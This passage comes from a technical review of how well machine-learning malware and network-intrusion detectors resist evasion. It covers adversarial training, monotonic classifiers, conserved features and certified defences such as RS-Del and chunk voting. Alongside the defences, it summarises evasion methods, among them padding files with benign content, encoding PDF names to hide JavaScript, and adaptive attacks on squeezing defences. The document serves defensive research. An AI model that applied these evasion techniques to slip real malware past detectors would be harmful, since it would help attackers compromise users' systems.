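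Phantomware increased the number of new files caught from 510 to 558 out of 570, but it also raised the false-positive rate from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Treating points near benign files as malware makes the detector more likely to flag anything in that area, and lowering its threshold might also have caught more malware. Rullo compared the detectors at different false-positive rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better recognition. Retraining on the eleven attacks had the same problem, with false-positive rates above 10% for three families.

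The retrained detectors also caught 1,886 of 1,961 adversarial examples, or 96%. But the attacker had designed these examples to fool the original MalConv, without knowing about the retraining. The attack was therefore not adaptive, although Rullo concludes that Phantomware neutralises adaptive threats.

### Families that the detector has never seen

In intrusion detection, "attack" usually means the malicious traffic itself, such as a flood of requests or an attempt to guess passwords. A detector could catch every slightly altered version of the attacks it was trained on and still miss a new type of attack. Some researchers nevertheless test detectors on altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones.

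Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, had planned to do the same. (A zero-day attack is one that defenders have not seen before.) To check this plan, Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data and tested whether detectors could recognise it. The detectors missed most flows from the removed families, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper.

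Zaro compared four detectors on a corrected version of a widely used network-flow dataset, with the false-positive rate set at 1%. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the sizes and timing of outgoing packets, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. The first column of figures shows the lowest detection rate under any of the attacks tested, and the second shows the average detection rate for six families, each left out of training in turn.

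| Detector | Known families, altered | Unseen families | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost (decision trees trained in sequence) | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| Attention-based network | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

Weak attacks do not explain the difference. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro used an exact solver to look for any allowed change that would evade them, and showed that at least 99.8% of the tested flows had none. Many of the altered flows in the main test broke the arithmetic relations between features, but correcting this left the differences much the same. In a second collection of flows, the differences were 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network.

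Results for individual attack families depended on what they had in common with the training data. Every detector recognised distributed floods of traffic without having been trained on any, probably because ordinary floods from a single source were still in the training data. XGBoost caught only 4% of password-guessing attacks, and the convolutional network caught none. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random choices made in sampling and training. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of its five runs and about a quarter in the other three.

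Zaro trained two detectors on benign traffic alone, to flag whatever looked unusual. At the same false-positive rate, they caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of the attack flows, far fewer than the random forest caught from families it had never seen. Benign traffic includes many strange but harmless flows, so a detector limited to 1% false alarms can flag only attacks that look even stranger.

In Zaro's experiment, a detector's resistance to altered versions of known attacks did not indicate that it would recognise new ones. Adversarial training aims for that resistance, but none of the four main detectors had undergone it, so the experiment does not show whether the training would help with unseen families.

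Adversarial training has therefore been shown to generalise only narrowly. With varied examples, it can protect a detector against attacks that search in a different way through changes the defender already knows about. The evidence that it protects against new changes is much weaker, and training on many attacks doesn't help much if they all explore the same few changes. For a defender with limited time, finding out what attackers can change is probably more useful than adding another way to search the known changes.

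## Can defenders make use of the limits on what attackers can change?

Malware has to keep working after its author alters it, and most attackers can add material to a program more easily than remove it. Defenders can build both facts into a detector instead of hoping that it learns them from adversarial examples. The detector may then resist attacks that nobody has tried, if the defenders are right about what attackers cannot do.

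### Treating similar API calls as one

Malware that sends data to its author's server may call HttpSendRequestA, a Windows function that is common in malware. To look less suspicious, the author could switch to HttpSendRequestW, which does much the same job and is rarer in malware. The replacement has to do the same job, so a defender can treat the two calls as one. This is the idea behind sequence squeezing, which Rosenberg and colleagues adapted from feature squeezing for images:

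1. Represent each of the 314 monitored API calls as a list of 32 numbers, chosen so that calls with similar uses have similar lists.
2. Merge the two most similar calls into a group, represented by their average. Repeat until 157 groups remain.
3. In each group, pick the call closest to the average as the group's representative.
4. Classify the program's original sequence of calls. Then replace every call with its group's representative and classify the sequence again.
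5. Flag the program as adversarial if the two scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest difference found in the training data.

Many of the groups made sense. For example, the procedure merged socket and WSASocketA, which both open a network connection. When it reduced the calls to about a third of their original number, it merged unrelated ones and accuracy fell by 7%. When it reduced them to two thirds, the defence caught 5% fewer adversarial examples. At the chosen size, the false-positive rate rose only from 0.89% to 0.99%, and the classifier did not need retraining.

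Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. Those figures are for an attacker who knows the classifier exactly but is unaware of the squeezing. A black-box attacker, who had to build a surrogate, still got 51% of the malware past the defence. Having less knowledge should not help an attacker, so the first attack probably dropped to 15% because it was fitted too closely to the undefended classifier.

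The adaptive attacker, who got 61% past, added only calls that represented their groups, because squeezing leaves those unchanged. The attacker altered the original and squeezed sequences together until their scores were close enough, but stopped after ten attempts, so an attacker who allowed more attempts might have done better. Because the attacks only added calls, the experiment did not test the switch from HttpSendRequestA to HttpSendRequestW.

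### Detectors whose scores never fall

Squeezing makes it harder for added calls to lower a program's score, while a monotonic classifier prevents this entirely, because its score never falls when a feature's value rises. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed such classifiers for malware detection in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*.

Incer and colleagues first asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature of a Windows program. An attacker can easily import an extra library function, but can't easily remove one that the malware uses. The reverse is true of a trusted company's digital signature, which anyone can remove but few malware authors can obtain. The detector can still use this feature if it records whether the signature is missing. Incer and colleagues dropped features that are easy to change in both directions,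 such as the addresses that a program contacts. They also merged functions that a program imports at the start with those it loads while running, because attackers can easily swap one kind for the other. This is much the same idea as squeezing, but done by hand.

Gimenez and colleagues put the argument in general terms, using the ordering of programs in which P ⪯ P′ means that the attacker can turn P into P′. Every program is reachable from itself, and an attacker who can turn P into P′ and P′ into P″ can turn P into P″. Some pairs are not ordered because the attacker cannot turn either program into the other. In other cases the attacker can go both ways, for instance by renaming a section of the file and changing the name back.

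Their Proposition 1 states that a detector is robust if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever P ⪯ P′, every feature of P′ is at least as large as the same feature of P, or φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) for short.
- Whenever x ≤ x′ for two feature vectors, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The proof is short. Suppose the detector flags P, so that P's score is at least the threshold τ. If the attacker turns P into P′, no feature falls, and so the score does not fall either:

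$$\tau \le f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P')).$$

The detector therefore flags P′ too, however many transformations the attacker used.

An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a malicious file contains 100 text strings, 40 of them suspicious, and its author adds 300 harmless ones. A detector that flags files with more than 30 suspicious strings still catches it, because the count remains 40. But the share of suspicious strings falls from 40% to 10%, so a detector that flags files with a share above 20% now misses it. The second detector is also monotonic, because its score rises with the share, but the attacker can lower the share.

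If an attacker can change a feature in both directions, the first condition requires the feature to have the same value before and after the attack. In practice, the detector has to ignore that feature.

Non-negative weights are one way to make a neural network monotonic. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that they make a malware detector considerably more robust. But according to *Mal2GCN* (2021), several later studies found that a detector of this kind, which reads raw bytes, was still vulnerable to material appended to the file. Non-negative weights satisfy only the second condition, and an attacker may still be able to lower the numbers the network computes from the bytes.

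The same approach can work for behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes classifiers for execution logs in which an added line can only raise the estimated probability that a program is malicious. Adding harmless API calls, as Rosenberg and colleagues' attackers did, would then not help a program evade detection. But a harmless program's score can never fall either, so the longer it runs, the more chances it has to cross the threshold.

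### Is every robust detector monotonic?

Gimenez and colleagues also argue for the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitable features. Their Proposition 2 states that, for any robust detector, there are functions g and h such that

$$f \circ \varphi = (f \circ h) \circ (g \circ \varphi)$$

and f∘h is monotonic. Here g turns the original features into new ones, and f∘h is the classifier that uses them.

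The proof ranks feature vectors by their scores. It assumes that if P ⪯ P′, then P′ scores at least as high as P. But the definition of robustness requires only that a detected program stays detected. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the attacker can lower a program's score from 2.1 to 1.5 but no further. The detector still flags the program, so it meets the definition, but the score has fallen and this step of the proof fails.

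The proposition as worded is still true, but trivially. Let g be the detector's own score f, and let h map each score to some feature vector that has that score. Then f∘h returns the score it receives, so it is monotonic. This works for every detector, including ones that anybody can evade. Security depends on the attacker being unable to lower the new features, and the proposition leaves out that condition.

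We can repair the result by using the decision instead of the score. Let d(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it doesn't. If the detector is robust, d is a feature that attackers cannot lower. A classifier that flags P exactly when d(P) is 1 is monotonic in d and makes the same decisions as the original detector.

Another repair is to strengthen the definition and require that no transformation lowers the score. The detector is then robust at every threshold, so an operator can change the threshold without making it vulnerable. In the example above, where scores can fall, an operator who raised the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 to reduce false alarms would make the detector vulnerable, because the attacker can lower the program's score from 2.1 to 1.5.

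Either way, the result does little to help find good features, because the new feature is the output of an existing robust detector. It does show that requiring a monotonic classifier does not, in principle, rule out any robust detector. The hard part is finding features that attackers cannot lower and that still distinguish malware from ordinary programs.

### What monotonicity costs

A monotonic detector that uses only features attackers can add cannot treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. In the invented Android example, adding three harmless features lowered the malicious app's score from 2.1 to 0.9. If we set all negative weights to zero, the app's score cannot fall below 2.1, whatever its author adds. But a genuine messaging app with the same six features now also scores 2.1, and the detector flags it. Raising the threshold above 2.1 would let both apps through.

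Incer and colleagues tested their detector on over a million programs. It caught 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features. They call this loss the "cost of security".

Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER's thousands of features for Windows programs with a set of 40 that they picked by hand because an attacker without the source code would find their values hard to reduce, such as the number of imported functions. The table shows each detector's AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one (guessing gives 50%). Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious files that stayed detected under all eight black-box attacks.

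| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain in robustness came from the choice of features. Moving from EMBER to the 40 features raised the robustness of ordinary boosted trees from 75.0% to 99.0% and lowered AUC by about 5 points. Making the trees monotonic as well lowered AUC by another 16 points and protected only two more of the 200 files. On EMBER, monotonic classifiers were no more robust than ordinary ones, as one would expect, because attackers can lower features such as byte proportions.

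This comparison slightly undervalues the monotonic detectors, because their guarantee also covers attacks outside the test. Each of the eight attacks had only 60 seconds per file and no knowledge of the detector's internals. A stronger attacker might do much better against the random forest, but no attacker limited to raising feature values could evade the monotonic trees. However, the guarantee depends on which transformations the attacker can use. Packing a program, for example, hides most of its imported functions, so it may lower the number that the detector can see.

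Newer designs pay less for monotonicity. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built an Android detector called MalSets, which works as follows:

1. A general text encoder turns each of the app's features, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers.
2. A small network converts each list into 200 non-negative numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value among all the app's features.
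4. It adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

If one feature has the value 0.9 in some position, adding 300 features with the value 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9. An average would fall, as the share of suspicious strings would. The text encoder and the small network don't have to be monotonic, because they process each feature separately, so an added feature cannot affect the others.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table compares the F1 scores of ordinary and monotonic versions of four designs when there is no attacker.

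| Design | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The monotonic version of MalSets did slightly better than the ordinary versions of the older designs, though another ordinary detector reached 43.6. One advantage of MalSets is that its encoder can handle features that did not exist during training. About 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in 2021. But this advantage explains little of the gap between MalSets and the other monotonic detectors, because a version of MalSets limited to the same 10,000 features as those detectors still scored 36.9.

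Five attacks, each allowed to add up to 100 pieces of benign code to an app, never got malware past any of the monotonic detectors. The strongest attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against the ordinary versions. The proof already guarantees the result for the monotonic detectors, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. But every layer has to meet the condition. When Herzog and colleagues made only DeepDrebin's last layer monotonic, the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

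They also tested what happens when the attacker alters every malicious app and the altered apps enter the monthly updates. The monotonic version of MalSets stayed at an F1 of 38.4. The ordinary version learned from the altered apps and fell only to 36.7, but it fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code to each app until the defender was unlikely to select it for labelling. The monotonic version is therefore better only if a large share of malware authors adapt to the detector. If we roughly assume that F1 falls in proportion to the share of malware that is altered, the ordinary version remains better until that share reaches somewhere between 54% and 85%.

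A defender can also run monotonic models alongside ordinary classifiers, as Microsoft began doing in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. The monotonic models detect less malware overall but catch some that the ordinary classifiers miss. In 2019, one of them was blocking otherwise undetected malware on about 200,000 devices a month. An attacker can still evade the ordinary classifiers by adding material, so the guarantee doesn't cover malware that only those classifiers detect.

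Microsoft's experience also shows how an assumption about attackers can fail. Incer and colleagues had kept digital signatures because they expected malware authors to struggle to get one from a trusted source. But some criminals obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, and LockerGoga, a ransomware strain from early 2019, carried a valid signature, so Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures. The more obvious way to evade a monotonic detector is to remove or disguise malicious features. Herzog and colleagues did not test this, and they describe removing such features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

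### Learning which features attackers can lower

Choosing features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn them from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace the call CreateFile with CreateFileEx. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so neither is safe on its own, but their sum stays the same. Their framework, ERDALT, looks for such combinations. It has two parts:

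- A linear layer L combines the original features into new ones. Training penalises it whenever an attack in the examples lowers one of the new features.
- A monotonic neural network classifies the program from the new features.

Let δ be the change that a single transformation makes to the features. If L(δ) ≥ 0 for every transformation available to the attacker, then after n transformations

$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge 0,$$

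because a linear layer turns a sum of changes into the sum of their effects. The new features have not fallen, so neither has the score. This is Proposition 3, and it requires the defender to know every possible δ. It also requires there to be only finitely many of them, which Gimenez and colleagues justify by assuming that a transformation changes every program's features by the same amount. That holds for counts but not for shares. Adding 300 harmless strings lowers the share of suspicious ones by 30 percentage points if 40 of the original 100 were suspicious, but by only 15 if 20 were.

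EMBER contains such shares, so the proposition does not cover the tested version of ERDALT, which they describe as only empirically robust. Each protected detector in the next table had access to 1,033 adversarial examples.

| Detector on EMBER features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no protection | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotonic network only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
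| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest on features that no example lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The two parts of ERDALT work much better together than the monotonic network does alone. But a simpler method, shown in the last row, beat ERDALT on both measures. Gimenez and colleagues dropped every feature that decreased in any of the examples and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. Adversarial training of a random forest gave a higher AUC, 97.6%, with about 95% robustness.

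All of these methods are attack-specific, and the attacks came from a single software package, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker with a new transformation. If no known attack lowers a feature, that may be only because nobody has tried.

### Features that malware cannot do without

Defenders can also look for the parts of malware that make it malicious. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, define a conserved feature as one that cannot be changed in isolation without breaking the malicious behaviour. They looked for such features in malicious PDF files. One of the detectors they used, SL2013, records which of 6,087 structural paths a file contains. A path is a chain of references to an object in the file. For example, /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript that runs when somebody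 opens the document.

They found the conserved features by experiment:

1. Delete one object from a malicious PDF and open the file in a sandbox, a controlled environment that records its behaviour. If the file still behaves maliciously, the object's path is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a benign file and test again. Keep the path only if this also stops the malicious behaviour.
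3. Combine the results from many files. Drop a path if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as needed it.

Only eight of SL2013's paths were conserved. Ordinary statistical selection would not have found these eight, because it selects features that distinguish malicious files from benign ones, and some conserved features, such as the path to a document's pages, are common in benign files too. When Tong and colleagues used it to pick eight features, only three were conserved.

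A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood every attack by EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs. But it was a poor detector, because it missed 11% of unaltered malware with the threshold set to flag 4% of benign files.

Tong and colleagues got better results by using all the features and constraining adversarial training so that the training attack could change any feature value except the conserved ones. The table shows the share of 100 malicious PDFs that two detectors still caught under attack by EvadeML. Hidost is a later version of SL2013.

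| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Altered feature values, no constraint | 62% | 70% |
| Altered feature values, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Real PDFs altered by EvadeML | 96% | 98% |

Without the constraint, the training attack can remove the features that make a file dangerous, and the detector then has to learn to flag what looks like a harmless document. This is probably why the unconstrained version also did worse on unaltered files.

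Training on EvadeML's output protected detectors against EvadeML about as well as training with conserved features did, but the protection did not carry over to a different attack. MalGAN, which adds features chosen by a neural network, nearly always evaded the detectors trained on EvadeML's output and never evaded those trained with conserved features. This result is more encouraging than most of the evidence on adversarial training for detectors. Training with conserved features probably carried over because the defender assumed the attacker could change everything except a few features, instead of copying what one attack program did. The evidence is limited because MalGAN altered only feature values and the test covered only 100 files.

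An attacker can respond by keeping the malicious part but hiding it from the software that extracts the features. The PDF standard allows each character in a name to be written as a code, so /JS can become /#4a#53. PDF readers treat the two as the same, but the feature extractor for another detector, PDFRate, did not recognise the coded version. Tong and colleagues used this trick against a version of PDFRate that relied only on conserved features, which caught none of the altered files. The version that used all features, with the conserved ones fixed in training, still caught 98%. Decoding names before extracting features would also defeat this trick, but not others, such as an attack that hid JavaScript at paths that SL2013 and Hidost did not record.

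### Signs that somebody has altered a file

Altering a program can leave traces that a detector can treat as suspicious in themselves. Gimenez and colleagues' 40 features include signs that somebody has removed a program's signature or changed its DOS stub, a short piece of code at the start of a Windows program, left over from an older operating system. Modern Windows doesn't need the stub, so it is a convenient place for attackers to put bytes that fool a detector.

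The attacker can respond by making changes elsewhere or by restoring the stub to its standard form. Restoring the stub is a problem for a monotonic detector if the original malware had an unusual one, because the standard stub lowers that feature's value. The attacker can then raise or lower the feature, so Proposition 1 no longer applies.

Packing leaves traces too. Incer and colleagues kept packer detection among their features because an attacker who packs a program presumably has a reason to. An attacker could respond by using a packer that the detection tool doesn't recognise.

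Rosenberg and colleagues argue that malware cannot add unlimited API calls, because a program that makes too many may look abnormal, for instance by using a lot of processor time. The extra calls also slow the malware down, which is a problem for ransomware because its author wants it to encrypt the most valuable files before anyone notices.

Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial signatures, which flag runs of calls seen only in adversarial examples, show how easily an informed attacker can avoid leaving traces. The adaptive attacker checked each added call against the list of suspicious runs and, if the call created one, added a different call elsewhere instead. This cut the share of altered malware caught from 75% to 12%.

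## What can be proved about a detector's robustness?

Unlike a test, a certificate covers every attack algorithm that stays within a stated perturbation set, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that set. A certificate can also apply to a file that the detector misclassifies, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificates reach at least a given distance, called the radius.

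### Randomised smoothing on images

Nobody can test every image within a norm limit. Randomised smoothing avoids the need to by replacing the classifier's single decision with a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses these steps:

1. Make 20 copies of the input and add random noise to the values in each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Classify the copies and note the most common label.
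2. Make 200 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound has at most a one in a thousand chance of being too high.
4. If p is above ½, return the label and the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 200 copies of a photograph get the label "cat". Then p is 0.966 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.83, so R is 0.25 × 1.83, or 0.46, and no change with an L2 size up to 0.46 can alter the label.

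The guarantee works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the old and new clouds still mostly overlap. In the example, a change of size 0.25 leaves at least 80% of the probability on "cat", and a change of 0.46 leaves at least half. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but makes the copies harder to classify.

Even for images, the certified changes are small. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best result on ImageNet by 2023 was a certified accuracy of 71% at an L2 radius of 127/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical photograph, shifts each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

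### Certificates for more than one norm

Interval bound propagation gives certificates without noise or voting. It replaces each colour value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting ranges through every layer of the network. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed change can alter the label. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so the method fails to certify some robust images.

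A network trained for certified robustness under one norm may have little under another. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network for certified robustness at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and another at an L2 limit of 0.5. The L-infinity network had a certified accuracy of only 6.0% at the L2 limit, and the L2 network had 0% at the L-infinity limit.

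They then trained networks for both norms by adding the two losses, using the higher one, or splitting each batch of images between the norms. This increased the share of images certified for both norms. It also improved certified accuracy for rotations, changes in brightness and altered patches, none of which the networks had trained on. This is encouraging evidence that robustness can carry over to new kinds of change. But the attacks were unforeseen only during training, since somebody still had to specify the range of rotations before the software could prove anything about them.

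### Deleting bytes at random

Noise of this kind makes no sense for a program's bytes. Inserting one byte also shifts all the later ones, so comparing two files position by position would find differences almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, therefore uses edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. It makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with the same high probability. A detector trained on files with bytes deleted in this way classifies each copy, and RS-Del combines the results by vote.

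Suppose that RS-Del deletes 99.5% of bytes and an attacker replaces 100 bytes of a malicious file. The deletion removes all 100 from a copy with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. What remains of such a copy could just as easily have come from the original file, so the attacker can influence at most 39% of the votes. If the detector flagged every copy of the original, at least 61% of the votes are still for "malicious".

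For insertions and deletions, the proof uses the longest sequence of bytes that appears in both files in the same order. Whenever the random deletion removes everything outside this shared sequence, the two files leave the same remnants. When a simple majority decides, the certified radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

where μ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p_del is the deletion probability. At 99.5% deletion, a 90% share gives a radius of 101 bytes and a unanimous vote gives 138.

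Huang and colleagues tested this on MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes, with the false-positive rate set at 0.5%.

| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

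At 99.5% deletion, certified accuracy was 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes. Each copy keeps only 0.5% of the file, but the 1,000 copies that vote on the label together contain more than 99% of its bytes. Accuracy fell more on a second collection of files, from 98.9% to 86.9% with 99% deletion.

A defender can enlarge the radius for malware by requiring fewer votes to flag a file. When 5% of the votes were enough, the median radius for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 bytes. Huang and colleagues made each vote stricter to keep false positives at 0.5%, and the detector missed no more malware than before. The radius for benign files fell to 10 bytes, which matters less because few attackers want a harmless file flagged.

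The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of bytes. At 99.5% deletion, this gave a median radius of 137 instructions or similar units, which can cover many more bytes. But the voting is slow, and an unoptimised version took about nine seconds to classify a 1-megabyte file on a desktop computer.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer inputs, which can usually lose more and still be classified correctly. An attacker who inserts material therefore also changes the deletion rate, which complicates the proof. Across four text tasks, including spam detection, the mean certified radius was more than 50% larger on average than with a fixed deletion rate, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. They did not test malware, but the method might help there too because programs vary so much in length.

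### Voting by chunks

A few hundred bytes is little compared with the whole new section an attacker can add to a file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that divides the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. The detector uses no randomness when it runs, so its certificate is certain, whereas each of Huang and colleagues' certificates had up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

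Suppose a file of 102,400 bytes has 200 chunks of 512 bytes, and the detector labels 170 malicious and 30 benign. "Malicious" leads by 140 votes and also wins ties. If an attacker overwrites a continuous block, or patch, of p bytes, the patch touches at most

$$\Delta = \lceil p/512 \rceil + 1$$

chunks. Each of these may switch sides, which reduces the lead by two, so the decision is safe as long as 2Δ is at most 140. This allows a patch of 35,328 bytes. Inserted material leaves the original votes alone and only adds new ones, so Δ itself can reach 140, which allows an insertion of 71,168 bytes. To stop an insertion in the middle of the file from shifting the later chunks, the method first pads each section to a whole number of chunks.

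The next table shows certified accuracy for MalConv with 512-byte chunks. Its accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1%, against 97.0% for ordinary MalConv.

| Size of the change, relative to the original file | Overwritten patch | Inserted payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

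The zeros result from majority voting, so better training cannot remove them. An attacker who controls half of a file's chunks, or adds as many chunks as the file already has, can outvote the rest. Small files are more vulnerable when chunks are large. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, so changing two votes decides the result.

Chunk voting is also weak against scattered changes, because even a two-byte patch can straddle two chunks. In the example, the guarantee therefore covers at most 35 separate patches, or 70 bytes if each is two bytes long. RS-Del's certificate, which relies on random deletion, covers a limited number of edits wherever they are, whereas chunk voting is better suited to attacks that change a few long blocks.

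Gibert and colleagues also combined several real attacks, which inserted material in different parts of 500 malicious files. Ordinary MalConv caught 33.0% of the altered files, RS-Del caught 66.0%, and chunk voting caught 85.2%. The certificate guaranteed detection of 81.6% of the altered files. The comparison is probably unfair to RS-Del, because Gibert and colleagues report deleting 3% of bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted 97% in their own tests against attacks.

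### Certificates for features and network traffic

Some certificates apply to a detector's features instead of the file's bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, make noisy copies of a Windows program's 2,381 EMBER features. In each copy, they set about 20% of the features to zero, in groups, and add noise to a tenth of the rest. They then calculate a radius with the formula used for randomised smoothing on images. In their example, 90 of 100 votes give a radius of 0.23.

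This guarantee does not hold, because the formula's proof requires noise on every value that the attacker can change. Suppose a classifier flags a program whenever one feature, currently positive, is no higher than its present value. It would flag about 96% of the copies, because the feature is unchanged in 72%, zero in 20% and lowered by noise in another 4%. If the attacker raises the feature by a tiny amount, far inside the supposed radius, the classifier stops flagging the 72% and the program passes as benign. The experiments don't make up for this, because even the unprotected detector caught 99.80% of the malware altered by the rewriting tool used as the attacker.

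Li's certificate for network traffic has a sounder basis. A language model classifies a text description of each flow, and Li adds noise only to features that the attacker sets directly, such as the number of outgoing packets. These make up 14 of the 25 features in one dataset. The standard proof still applies if the attacker changes only these features.

An attacker who can shift 14 features of a network flow by 0.05 each on the normalised scale can move the flow an L2 distance of up to 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. At that radius, two language models had certified accuracies of 69.4% and 55.0%. On two other collections, the figures ranged from 64.9% to 100%, though one of these needed extra noisy training examples. Without training on noisy flows, certified accuracy was only 14% to 57% on the two collections tested, even at the smaller radius of 0.05.

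Real traffic can easily fall outside this certificate. Turning a TCP flag on or off is a change of 1, more than twice the largest radius that 200 votes can give at the noise level in these tests. An attacker can make a change that large, though Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags because no change within the radius can flip one. With four times the noise, the median radius for one model rose to 1.83 on one collection, which would cover a flipped flag, but for another model on a different collection it stayed just below 1.

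A more basic problem is that sending extra packets also changes the flow's overall timing statistics, which Li classes as indirectly controllable and leaves out of the perturbation set. The proof assumes that these statistics stay fixed, so it may not cover even a small change to real traffic.

For detectors made of decision trees, an exact solver like the one Zaro used can provide a certificate without any noise.

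### How certified radii compare with real attacks

Huang and colleagues ran published attacks on ordinary MalConv and on RS-Del with 97% deletion, which can certify robustness to edits of at most 22 bytes. The table shows results for the first collection of files.

| Attack | Median edit distance | Success, ordinary MalConv | Success, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
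| Changes the unused DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Overwrites unused space or bytes at the end | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Adds sections from benign programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

A radius of 137 bytes would cover typical examples of the first two attacks, but these rarely succeeded even against ordinary MalConv. The other three attacks make changes more than a hundred times larger than this radius. Outside the certified radius, RS-Del helped in some cases and did harm in others. On the second collection, it reduced the success rate of the attack on unused space from 96.0% to 43.9%, but raised that of the attack that adds benign sections from 76.2% to 100%.

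Chunk voting allows much larger changes, but Gibert and colleagues tested only files of up to 1 megabyte. Adding 2.10 megabytes would more than double the size of any of these files, and the certificate does not cover a change that large. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the vote could evade it in this way.

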